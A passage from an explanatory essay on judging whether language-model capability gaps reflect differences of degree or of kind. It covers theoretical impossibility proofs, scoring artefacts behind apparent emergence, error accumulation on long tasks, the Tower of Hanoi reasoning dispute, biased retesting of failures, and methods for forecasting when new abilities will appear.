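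The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one square at a time. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the current square, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to work out where the machine is, finds the last time it was there, and retrieves the symbol it wrote then. Conversely, an ordinary computer can carry out each forward pass in polynomial time, so a transformer limited to a polynomial number of passes can't solve problems outside P.

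The transformers in this proof differ slightly from commercial ones. Each part of the attention mechanism, which gathers information from other positions, has to divide its attention equally among some positions and ignore the rest. A position can't attend to itself, and the step that rescales the network's numbers is a little more flexible than usual. The equal division may not matter much, since Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can also imitate any Turing machine if their chains can be as long as necessary. The length of the chains is a bigger worry. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain that grows as the square of the input's length would have a million tokens, and one that grows as the cube would have a billion. Merrill and Sabharwal accept that chains this long are probably impractical for a large model.

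When Merrill and Sabharwal published their impossibility proof in July 2022, there was already a way round the limit. This was the "scratchpad", an early form of written working, which they credit to a 2021 paper by Maxwell Nye and colleagues. The perceptron's limit, by contrast, had lasted 17 years. A forecaster who pushed back their dates because of the 2022 proof would have been making a mistake.

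In January 2025, Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* described several impossibility proofs as suggesting "a hard limit" on language models, and concluded that chain of thought merely allows more sophisticated pattern matching. But if a network with enough room to write out intermediate steps can carry out any polynomial-time procedure, calling it a pattern matcher doesn't identify anything it can't compute. The article was right that some tasks will always be too complex for a given system. Binghui Peng, who worked on some of the proofs, told the magazine that larger models can solve much harder problems, but still struggle if the problems grow too.

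### What a network can represent and what training finds

A proof that no weights would let a class of networks do a task applies to every trained model in that class, because training can't find weights that don't exist. But a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal make this point about their own result, and Haotian Ye, who proved related results about chain of thought, gave Quanta Magazine a similar warning.

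He and colleagues tested small transformers in both situations. Transformers that learned to write the running result after each instruction solved the 60-order problem perfectly at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what random guessing would give (1.7%), as the theory predicts for a network that has to answer at once.

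The researchers then gave the same problem, described as rotations of an object, to Qwen3-32B, an openly available reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. In theory, a transformer that writes out its working can solve this problem, but the model got only 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight, even when it could finish its chain of reasoning. Small errors can compound over a long chain, but we can't tell from the theorem whether that happened here. On a related problem that one forward pass can solve in principle, small transformers that answered at once got only a quarter of the longest lists right, because they hadn't learned the solution in training.

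If the theorems permit a failure but don't require it, only experiments can show whether it is one of degree or of kind. It may well be one of degree, since more data or longer training might fix it. It could also be one of kind for a reason nobody has proved, such as a training method that never finds the right solution at any scale.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as though it were a fact. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that scaling can never eliminate hallucination. Its first theorem uses a diagonal argument, a technique from Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. The argument starts with a list of every possible language model and a list of every possible question. It then constructs an answer key that differs from the first model's answer on the first question,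 from the second model's answer on the second question, and so on down both lists. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

The argument is valid, but its answer key consists of whatever answers differ from the models', not facts about the world, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular model will be wrong about the capital of France. Under its definition, "I don't know" is also a hallucination if the key contains something else. Ziwei Xu and colleagues had used a similarly broad definition in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), counting any mismatch between a model and the correct function as a hallucination.

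Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model must fail on infinitely many questions. In their printed proof, they choose which model to contradict on question k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the construction guarantees only one failure per model, as before. The proof would work if they chose every model infinitely often.

The next theorem concerns the real problem of deciding whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a language model were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could put the right answers for those programs in a table and use the model for all the others. Together, the table and the model would make a program that was always right. Turing showed that this is impossible, so the model must be wrong about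 infinitely many programs.

But this theorem assumes that the model must answer yes or no. If the model may also decline to answer, the conclusion no longer follows. For example, a checker could run the program for a million steps, then answer "it stops" if the program has stopped and "I don't know" otherwise. It would leave infinitely many questions unanswered, but it would never give a false answer.

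*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) makes the general version of this argument. It points out that one could easily build a system that answers questions using a fixed database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The paper attributes much of hallucination to tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a model that is 30% sure gains an average of 0.3 points by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average.

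Their argument refutes the claim of logical necessity, but a database with a calculator is very different from a general assistant, which has to judge whether it knows the answer to questions on every subject and can misjudge. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, calls the inevitability theorems existence proofs because they show that failures must occur but not how many to expect. Majumdar divides the shortfall from perfect reliability into missing information and irreducible ambiguity. Factual questions involve only missing information, so in principle a model could close the gap by looking it up. Creative writing also involves matters of taste, which have no single right answer.

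In practice, models guess at very different rates. Artificial Analysis, an AI testing company, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, which measures how often a model guesses instead of abstaining on the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The company reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

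Each rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those where it abstained. A model that gets 60 questions out of 100 right and has a rate of 50% gives 20 wrong answers and abstains 20 times. A model could score 0% by never answering, so a low rate is impressive only if the model also gets a good number of questions right. Still, the inevitability theorems apply equally to all four models, so they can't explain a fifteenfold difference in their rates. The rates alone don't show how much of that difference comes from size and how much from training.

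### Questions to ask of any proof

What an impossibility proof shows about a capability gap depends on which class of systems it covers. The class may be too narrow to include the product under discussion, as when someone applies a theorem about single forward passes to a chatbot that writes pages of working and runs code. It can also be too wide to distinguish one design from another. The theorems that Mohsin and colleagues present cover every computer program, so any program that replaced language models would have the same limits. Minsky and Papert's theorem was far more informative, because it ruled out one class of networks for a task that slightly different networks could do.

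It also matters whether the real system gets more or fewer resources than the proof allows. He and colleagues trained some of their transformers to write down only some of the running results in the 60-order problem. All of these did no better than guessing, and only the transformers that wrote down every result succeeded. A developer who shortens a model's chains to save money may therefore bring back the old limit.

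Many impossibility proofs concern the worst case, which may be rare. A task can lie outside TC0 even if a single forward pass gets all but a tiny fraction of its inputs right. Similarly, nobody has found a method that is fast in every case for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, but Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that modern software can often solve practical examples or come close.

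Learning about typical cases requires measurement. He and colleagues tested four open reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, replacing their chains of thought with filler. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The largest model could solve more problems without its chain than the smaller models could, but it needed the chain for about as many problems as they did. Written steps therefore seem to matter on ordinary problems too, although a model that has learned to reason in writing may do worse without it than one trained to answer directly.

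People may be subject to the same limit. After one glance at a long list of instructions, you would probably fail to name the final order of the cups, but you would succeed with a pencil and enough time. People also have no method that determines in every case whether a program will stop, yet programmers still write software that works, so Turing's theorem can't explain why a model does worse than they do.

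## Checking whether the measurement produces the gap

When no theorem proves a task impossible for a model, the evidence for a gap is usually a test score. A strict marking rule can hide steady improvement, and a careless retest can make an unchanged model look better. It's worth checking for these effects before asking whether scaling will close a gap, because they sometimes account for most of it.

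### Scoring

Many tests use exact-match scoring, which counts an answer as right only if every part of it is right. Suppose an answer has L parts, such as the digits of a sum, and a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the first two parts right with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and the whole answer with probability

accuracy = p^L

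On a task with ten parts that must all be right, a model that gets each part right half the time scores 0.1%. At 90% per part it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. Someone who sees only the scores will think that the model made no progress for a long time and then suddenly learned the task. A short test makes this worse, because on 100 questions the weakest of these models has a 91% chance of getting no answers right and will probably look as if it can't do the task at all.

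*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Before the ability appears, the gap looks like a difference of kind. A forecaster who had only the flat part of the curve might reasonably conclude that scaling doesn't help.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the reported jumps came from the scoring. They tested four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, the ability to produce the longer answers seemed to appear suddenly. When they rescored the same outputs by how many tokens needed to be added, deleted or replaced to correct them,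 the improvement became smooth. When they added more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts, although they acknowledged that errors in different tokens aren't really independent.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the jumps that researchers had reported on BIG-Bench. More than 92% of them appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or a multiple-choice rule that gives a point if the model's most probable option is correct. A threshold, rather than the formula, explains the jumps under the multiple-choice rule. As models grow, the probability they give to the right option can climb from 5% to 40% without earning a point, as long as some wrong option stays at 45%. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched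 to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer. They also made image classifiers that improved smoothly seem to gain an ability suddenly, by giving credit only for classifying several images correctly.

Jason Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, was not persuaded. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he pointed out that exact match is often what we care about. If you ask for 15 + 23, you want 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use. He agreed that a smooth measure would be valuable if it predicted when the exact-match score would rise sharply, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Some jumps also remained under a smooth measure. On a task of writing words in the phonetic alphabet, even the models' average prediction error had a large kink.

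Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, suggests that many real jumps in capability come from gradual improvement. An athlete in training jumps a little higher each week, but their chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Reasoning can improve in the same way because it often takes a series of steps that all have to be right. In arithmetic, we know the steps and can score them one by one. For an unsolved problem, we may not know the steps until somebody solves it, so a forecaster has no smooth curve to extrapolate.

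Later experiments suggest that scoring explains some jumps but not all. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from history to law. The models did no better than guessing until their average prediction error on the training text fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability the models assigned to the right option instead of counting correct answers.

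*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) qualifies the earlier argument. A multiple-choice score depends on the probability a model gives to each of the wrong options as well as the right one, and the probabilities of the wrong options are hard to predict. On one set of school science questions, the model's raw probability for the right answer correlated strongly with computing power for about 90% of the questions. When that probability was compared only with those of the other listed options, the correlation was strong for about 40%. Switching to the Brier score did not restore predictability.

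Random variation between training runs can also make a gradual change look like a jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share in the successful cluster grew gradually with size. But developers usually train only one large model of each size, so they see a jump whenever one model lands in the lower cluster and the next in the upper. The clusters remained under a continuous measure, so scoring by exact match didn't create them.

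The same experiment contains a small but clear difference of kind. Zhao and colleagues found that transformers with only one layer added numbers of familiar length perfectly but always failed on the longer numbers, however wide the models were. Adding layers removed this limit. The one-layer models failed whatever their random seed, so the result wasn't just one unlucky run.

Scoring the parts of an answer as well as the whole is an obvious precaution, but partial credit can mislead too. Suppose each answer has ten parts and a model gets 90% of the parts right on average. It gets 35% of answers entirely right if its errors are independent, 90% if they all fall in one answer out of ten, and none if every answer has exactly one wrong part. The last case deserves the closest scrutiny, because the model may be failing at the same difficult part every time, such as carrying a digit. Its average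 could then have risen to 90% through improvement on the easy parts, without the model getting any closer to a right answer.

### Long tasks

The same formula applies to a task with L steps. Setting p^L equal to a half and solving for L gives the length at which a model succeeds half the time:

L = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a model completes each step of a task correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it has about a 50% chance of completing a task of 7 steps when p is 0.9, 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 steps when p is 0.999. The last improvement adds less than one percentage point to the score on a single-step test, but makes the task the model can complete at that success rate ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress can appear to slow on tests made up of short tasks while the length of task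 that models can finish is growing quickly.

In 2023 LeCun used the same mathematics to argue that language models were doomed, because each token they write builds on the ones before. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens stays right with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as the answer gets longer. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. If LeCun is right, the gap is a difference of kind, because scaling can reduce e but can't make it zero.

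The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the error rate doesn't depend on what the model has already written and that errors can't be corrected. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out, a transformer can look back over its own output, so its errors aren't independent. It can also correct them. Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of its steps but corrects nine out of ten of these errors. Only 0.1% of its steps then leave an uncorrected error, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

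Seeing its own earlier answers can also make a model less accurate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The task required no planning and no recall of facts. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but the accuracy of even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 steps. The researchers then edited the record of a model's earlier answers and found that the more mistakes they inserted, the more new ones the model made. Larger models kept an accurate total for longer, but the inserted mistakes affected them no less.

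Models that reasoned in writing before each answer didn't show this tendency for errors to lead to more errors. They could also complete many more steps in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3, answering at once, couldn't manage even four steps, while R1, the reasoning version, could do over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. LeCun had therefore identified a real weakness, though not a limit on language models in general. For models that answer without written working, the tendency may even be a difference of kind, since a change of method reduced it and an increase in size didn't.

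The formula is still a useful baseline, but a forecast based on accuracy at the first step will be too optimistic if errors accumulate and too pessimistic if the model corrects them. Testers can find out which happens by also measuring the error rate at the tenth and hundredth steps.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study that raised nearly all of these problems at once. They tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks,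 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In the other puzzles, models had to swap two rows of checkers, rearrange stacks of blocks, or take actors and their jealous agents across a river.

The researchers ran each model 25 times on each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and used a program to check every move. They compared models that reason in writing with versions of the same models that don't. On the easiest puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on harder puzzles, but on the hardest, both kinds scored about zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning nearly always solved the puzzle with five disks and almost never with eight. Near the size where they began to fail, the reasoning models started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

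Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Marcus called the study "pretty devastating" in Communications of the ACM. He pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the same puzzle with AI in 1957.

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came within days. Claude Opus largely wrote the comment, which blamed the design of the test. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit. Models sometimes also stopped on purpose, and one wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". Worse, some of the river puzzles had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat that holds three can take at most five pairs across safely, but the Apple group had tested larger numbers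 and marked every model wrong. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were correct.

Shojaee and colleagues conceded some of this. They removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river puzzles with six or more pairs, but they kept their conclusions. Their main argument was that the models went wrong long before they reached the token limit. With eight disks the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it came within the first 100 moves. Most models failed the river puzzle even with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In the corrected version of the comment, Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the token limit and suggests that the models stopped before they had to. Stopping early may explain some unfinished lists, but it can't explain a wrong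 move at move 40.

Lawsen's programming test doesn't help much either. He ran only a few trials, and the Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise. His result shows that the models knew the algorithm, but the models the Apple group tested couldn't carry it out even when they were given it.

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether ordinary bad luck over a long series of moves could explain the collapse. They made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, and it still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. This test isn't decisive, because a model with no randomness can still make mistakes. Calculating the error rate per move is a better test. A model that completes 31 moves correctly 95% of the time has an error rate of about 0.17% per move. If this rate stayed constant, it should complete 255 moves about two times in three, but Claude hardly ever did. Something must have made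 each move harder, either the larger puzzle or the longer list of moves already written.

### A million moves without an error

An experiment from November 2025 suggests that the list was to blame. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't produce long reasoning before it answers, and gave it no tools.

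MAKER relied heavily on its harness. In each call, the harness gave the model the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and requested only one move and the resulting position. It discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because preliminary tests had shown that such replies were more likely to be wrong. It collected answers to each step until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the position from that answer to the next call.

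If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is the lead required. The model made a mistake in roughly one step in a thousand. Without voting, it would have made about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. With a lead of three, a vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the full run has a 99.9% chance of success. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which means that much longer tasks need only slightly more votes. This depends on the mistakes being largely independent, and they weren't entirely. One step took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. Still, this is a good answer to LeCun's argument. The model made as many mistakes as ever, but the harness caught them before they could affect later steps.

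In their preliminary tests, Meyerson and colleagues also found that adding disks hardly changed the error rate per move, provided the model saw the current position each time. So the models in Apple's test probably failed because they had to work out the position from an ever longer list of their own moves. Sinha and colleagues had already interpreted the Apple results this way, arguing that the models knew the plan but failed to execute it. *LEAD* (2026) applies the same one-step method to the Hanoi and checkers puzzles and has the model give its move and the new position separately, which distinguishes a bad choice of move from a failure to update the board.

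None of this settles whether the gap in Apple's test was one of degree or of kind, because the study varied the size of the puzzles but not the size of the models. The collapse at eight disks shows that the 2025 models had a limit. To find out whether that limit changes with scale, researchers would have to run the same puzzles on progressively larger models of the same design. GPT-5's 2,100 steps suggest that such limits do change, but that was a different task, and GPT-5 may have differed from earlier models in more than size.

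MAKER shows that a language model in a suitable harness can execute a very long procedure. It doesn't show that the model could have devised the procedure, because the harness supplied it, though Meyerson and colleagues say it is the strategy models most often suggest when asked. Their puzzle also divides neatly into identical steps, and they acknowledge that some important problems may not. The more a harness supplies, the less we can infer about the model from a success. Harnesses also affect scores on ARC-AGI-3, so researchers should always report what the harness did when they publish a result.

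### Comparing models with people

Marcus admitted that many people also fail at eight disks, which weakens the Apple study. He replied that we invented computers to do such tedious things reliably, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a machine. That is a reasonable standard for a product, but it no longer measures the gap between the model and people. He also argued that people fail because they run out of memory, which shouldn't limit a machine with gigabytes of it. But a machine can store a list of moves without using it well. For the models that Sinha and colleagues tested without written reasoning, a record that contained mistakes made performance worse.

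In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they actually say when they are tired, distracted or short of memory. Someone who gets lost halfway through a very long sentence still knows the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He argued that when a person and a machine behave differently, the cause may be a difference in what they can do or only in the conditions under which they have to do it. He recommended giving both the same constraints, or adapting the task to suit each.

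One of his examples comes from image recognition. Some pictures look like meaningless static to people, but a classifier confidently labels them as everyday objects. The classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list, while a person is free to say "static". When experimenters gave people a choice of labels and asked them to guess the machine's answer, they did better than chance. People and the classifier still interpret the pictures differently, but the difference is smaller than the original comparison suggested.

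A person playing the Tower of Hanoi with wooden pegs can always see the current position, but the models in Apple's test couldn't. A fair comparison could have people write out all 255 moves on paper without pegs, diagrams or crossings-out, or it could show the model the position after every move, as MAKER did. The Apple paper compares models only with one another. Iman Mirzadeh, one of its lead authors, told Marcus that the argument was never that humans have no limits. Mirzadeh thought the telling result was that the models did no better when given the algorithm. Mirzadeh may be right, but we don't know how much the algorithm would help people working under the same conditions.

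This distinction can excuse any failure, because a model's defender can always say that it is competent but some obstacle prevented it from showing that. The excuse becomes testable if the defender names the obstacle and someone removes it to see whether the model then succeeds. By this test, the token limit does not explain the failures at eight disks, because the models had room for the whole solution. The need to track the position is a much better explanation, since a weaker model succeeded when the harness tracked the position for it.

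### Retesting only the failures

As Davis objected, Alexander's retest of failed prompts could not reveal any answers that had got worse. This kind of retest can also make it look as though there has been progress when there has been none.

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of getting each of 100 items right, and never changes. On the first test it gets 40 right and 60 wrong. If someone retests only the 60 failures, the model will get about 24 of them right, and it will look as if 40% of its failures have been fixed. If they also retested the other 40 items, the model would get about 24 of those wrong, so its total would still be about 40.

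Alexander's samples were small enough for this to matter. An unchanged model with a 40% success rate would get at least four out of six old failures right 18% of the time, and at least five out of nine 27% of the time. It would reach seven out of nine, Alexander's most generous count, only 2.5% of the time. There was probably some real improvement, as Marcus granted, but the retest exaggerated it by an unknown amount. Davis put the full set of questions from his and Marcus's 2020 article to the newer version of GPT-3, and Marcus reported a far more modest gain. The newer version gave fewer absurd answers and got some more questions right, but it also failed some that the older version had answered correctly.

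Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse by retesting only the 40 successes and concluding that the model has lost 60% of its abilities. Publishing a list of failures without saying how many prompts were tried has a similar effect, although Marcus and Davis did publish their full results. A fair retest runs every item several times on both the old model and the new one, and adds fresh items in case the old ones have entered the training data.

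Selection can also affect which results get reported. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo noted that BIG-Bench had at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules for each and about ten families of models, which gives some 88,000 curves. Even if only one curve in a thousand showed a sudden jump by chance, a researcher who looked through them all would find about 88 jumps to report. A jump is therefore stronger evidence if the researcher chose the task and the scoring rule before looking at the curve, or if the jump appears again when somebody trains another model.

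## Reading how the ability grows

Once researchers have ruled out the scoring rule, the harness and selective retesting as explanations for the gap, they can plot the score against computing power to see whether scale is closing it. Some curve shapes are much more informative than others.

### What to plot and what the shapes mean

The models on the plot should share a design and training recipe and differ only in size or length of training. Successive commercial products rarely meet this condition. The horizontal axis shows computing power on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies it by the same amount, and the vertical axis shows the success rate on fresh items. It helps to mark the score expected from guessing and the highest achievable score, which is below 100% if some of the official answers are wrong.

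If scores rise steadily with computing power, that suggests a difference of degree, and the slope shows whether scaling could close the gap affordably. At two percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing power, closing a forty-point gap would take twenty tenfold increases.

A long stretch of floor-level scores followed by a rise also means a difference of degree, provided the method stayed the same. Nobody can recognise this pattern until the rise begins. If the difference is one of kind, scores should level off below success, but a shortage of training data or faulty questions can also cause a plateau. Falling scores have been a poor guide in practice, although they look worse for scaling than any other pattern.

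Many disputes are about tasks on which models score at the floor, because people argue about abilities that models don't yet have. A floor score is consistent with both a difference of degree and a difference of kind until someone finds another measurement that changes while the score stays flat.

### Progress inside the network

The clearest example is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, quite suddenly starts getting new ones right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 makes 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the others for thousands of epochs, or passes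 through the training examples. At around epoch 10,000, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

When Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart, they found that it turned each number into an angle on a circle, added the angles with trigonometric identities and read off the answer. It did this at five frequencies, or speeds of going round the circle. They then measured the error the network would have had at earlier stages of training using those five frequencies alone. This error started to fall at some point after epoch 1,400, well before the test score moved. Over the same period, removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to the network's performance on its training examples, so it was coming to depend on them. Someone checking at epoch 9,000 could still reasonably have dismissed the network as a memoriser, because the test score jumped only later, as the network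 shed what it had memorised.

The floor had therefore hidden gradual progress, as the degree view predicts. But this progress depended on weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the network's parameters. Networks trained without weight decay or something similar never generalised, so for them the same gap looked like a difference of kind rather than degree.

This method is hard to use for forecasting, because the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to look for. They acknowledged that they couldn't have predicted when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, reports that researchers still usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training.

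Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when models would develop induction, the ability to continue a repeated passage the way it went last time. In a transformer, a component that looks back at the preceding token forms first, and induction follows. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, and set an alarm to go off when this component reached a certain strength. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training, typically 975 steps after the alarm. The order of the alarms across the 30 runs almost exactly matched the order in which induction appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be perfect). Training error tracked the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the change was already under way. Howe then tested the same rule on 20 new runs in two unfamiliar settings, and induction appeared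 within the predicted 300-step window in 19 of the runs.

Howe also trained 15 models that could never learn induction. Ten were trained only on text without repetition, and five had a single layer, which isn't enough. Performance stayed at the floor in all 15 and the measure gave no alarms, so in this setting it distinguished models that would later improve from models that wouldn't. Howe then invented a language in which attending to the preceding token was useful for another reason, and the measure gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction couldn't form. Also requiring an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour removed the false alarms. For most of the abilities that people argue about, nobody has identified an early sign of either sort.

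Language models trained on ordinary text can also show little outward sign of an ability before it appears. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, an open family of models with published checkpoints. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On one task, continuing a repeated list of numbers, some small models never learned the skill while others of the same size did. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models tended to learn it earlier. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, so a smoother score would have given no warning.

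Yet the model already had most of what the task required before the jump. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, most of the missing ability appeared. In an artificial task where they knew which tokens mattered, they nudged the heads towards those tokens, and the model learned smoothly and almost instantly instead of going through a long plateau. A model that scores zero may therefore lack only a small part of what the task requires, and a bigger model is likely to learn that part sooner.

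### Counting rare successes

It's also possible to look beneath a floor without opening up the model, by giving it far more attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, had models attempt each item until they succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 tries. A model that first succeeds on try 20,000 has an estimated success rate of 0.005%, which an ordinary test would record as zero. They expected the success rate p to grow with the number of parameters N according to

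p = exp(−c × N^(−a))

where c and a are constants that they estimated from the smaller models. Suppose that a is 0.3 and the smallest model succeeds once in 100,000 tries. A model ten times as large will then succeed 0.3% of the time, one a hundred times as large 5.5%, and one a thousand times as large 23%. If each model gets a single try at 100 questions, the two smallest will probably score zero and seem equally hopeless, although one is about 300 times as likely to succeed as the other.

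Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. On a test of writing short programs, they predicted 5.987% and the model scored 5.990%. They were less accurate on naming films from emoji, where they predicted 0.31% and the model scored 0.26%. These results are impressive for scores that small, but the predicted model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used to predict it.

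The formula also failed on eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns. On five of them, success grew faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the small models would have been too pessimistic. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes never succeeded. Hu and colleagues showed mathematically that having many steps can't explain the acceleration. If each step follows the formula, the hardest step increasingly limits success on the whole task, and growth slows. They suggested that a better internal mechanism takes over as models get larger, but their only evidence was that a curve based on this idea fitted the results well.

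A success rate that rises with model size is useful evidence that models are starting to learn, but a few lucky successes are not. Hu and colleagues had to drop films whose titles were common words, such as "it", because a model could produce those by accident. The method also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where guessing already gets 25% right and hides small improvements. Zero successes in 100,000 tries shows only that the success rate on that item is probably below 3 in 100,000.

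### Training small models on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, asked whether models that are still guessing can show when larger ones will stop. They relied on fine-tuning, which means giving a model extra training on examples of the task. Fine-tuning lifts weaker models off the floor, and the more examples they get, the weaker the models that it can lift. Snell and colleagues described the take-off point with the formula

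E = k × (log D)^a + C

where E is the general prediction error at which models start to beat guessing, D is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants to estimate. They fitted the formula to fine-tuned models, then worked backwards to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

They tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models, using four benchmarks: MMLU exam questions, school maths problems, common-sense questions and judgements of grammar. They made the predictions from checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all of which still scored at the floor, and checked them against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four predictions fell within 0.1 nats of the true take-off point. A nat is a unit of prediction error. When the error falls by 0.1 nats, the model typically gives the actual next token about 10% more probability.

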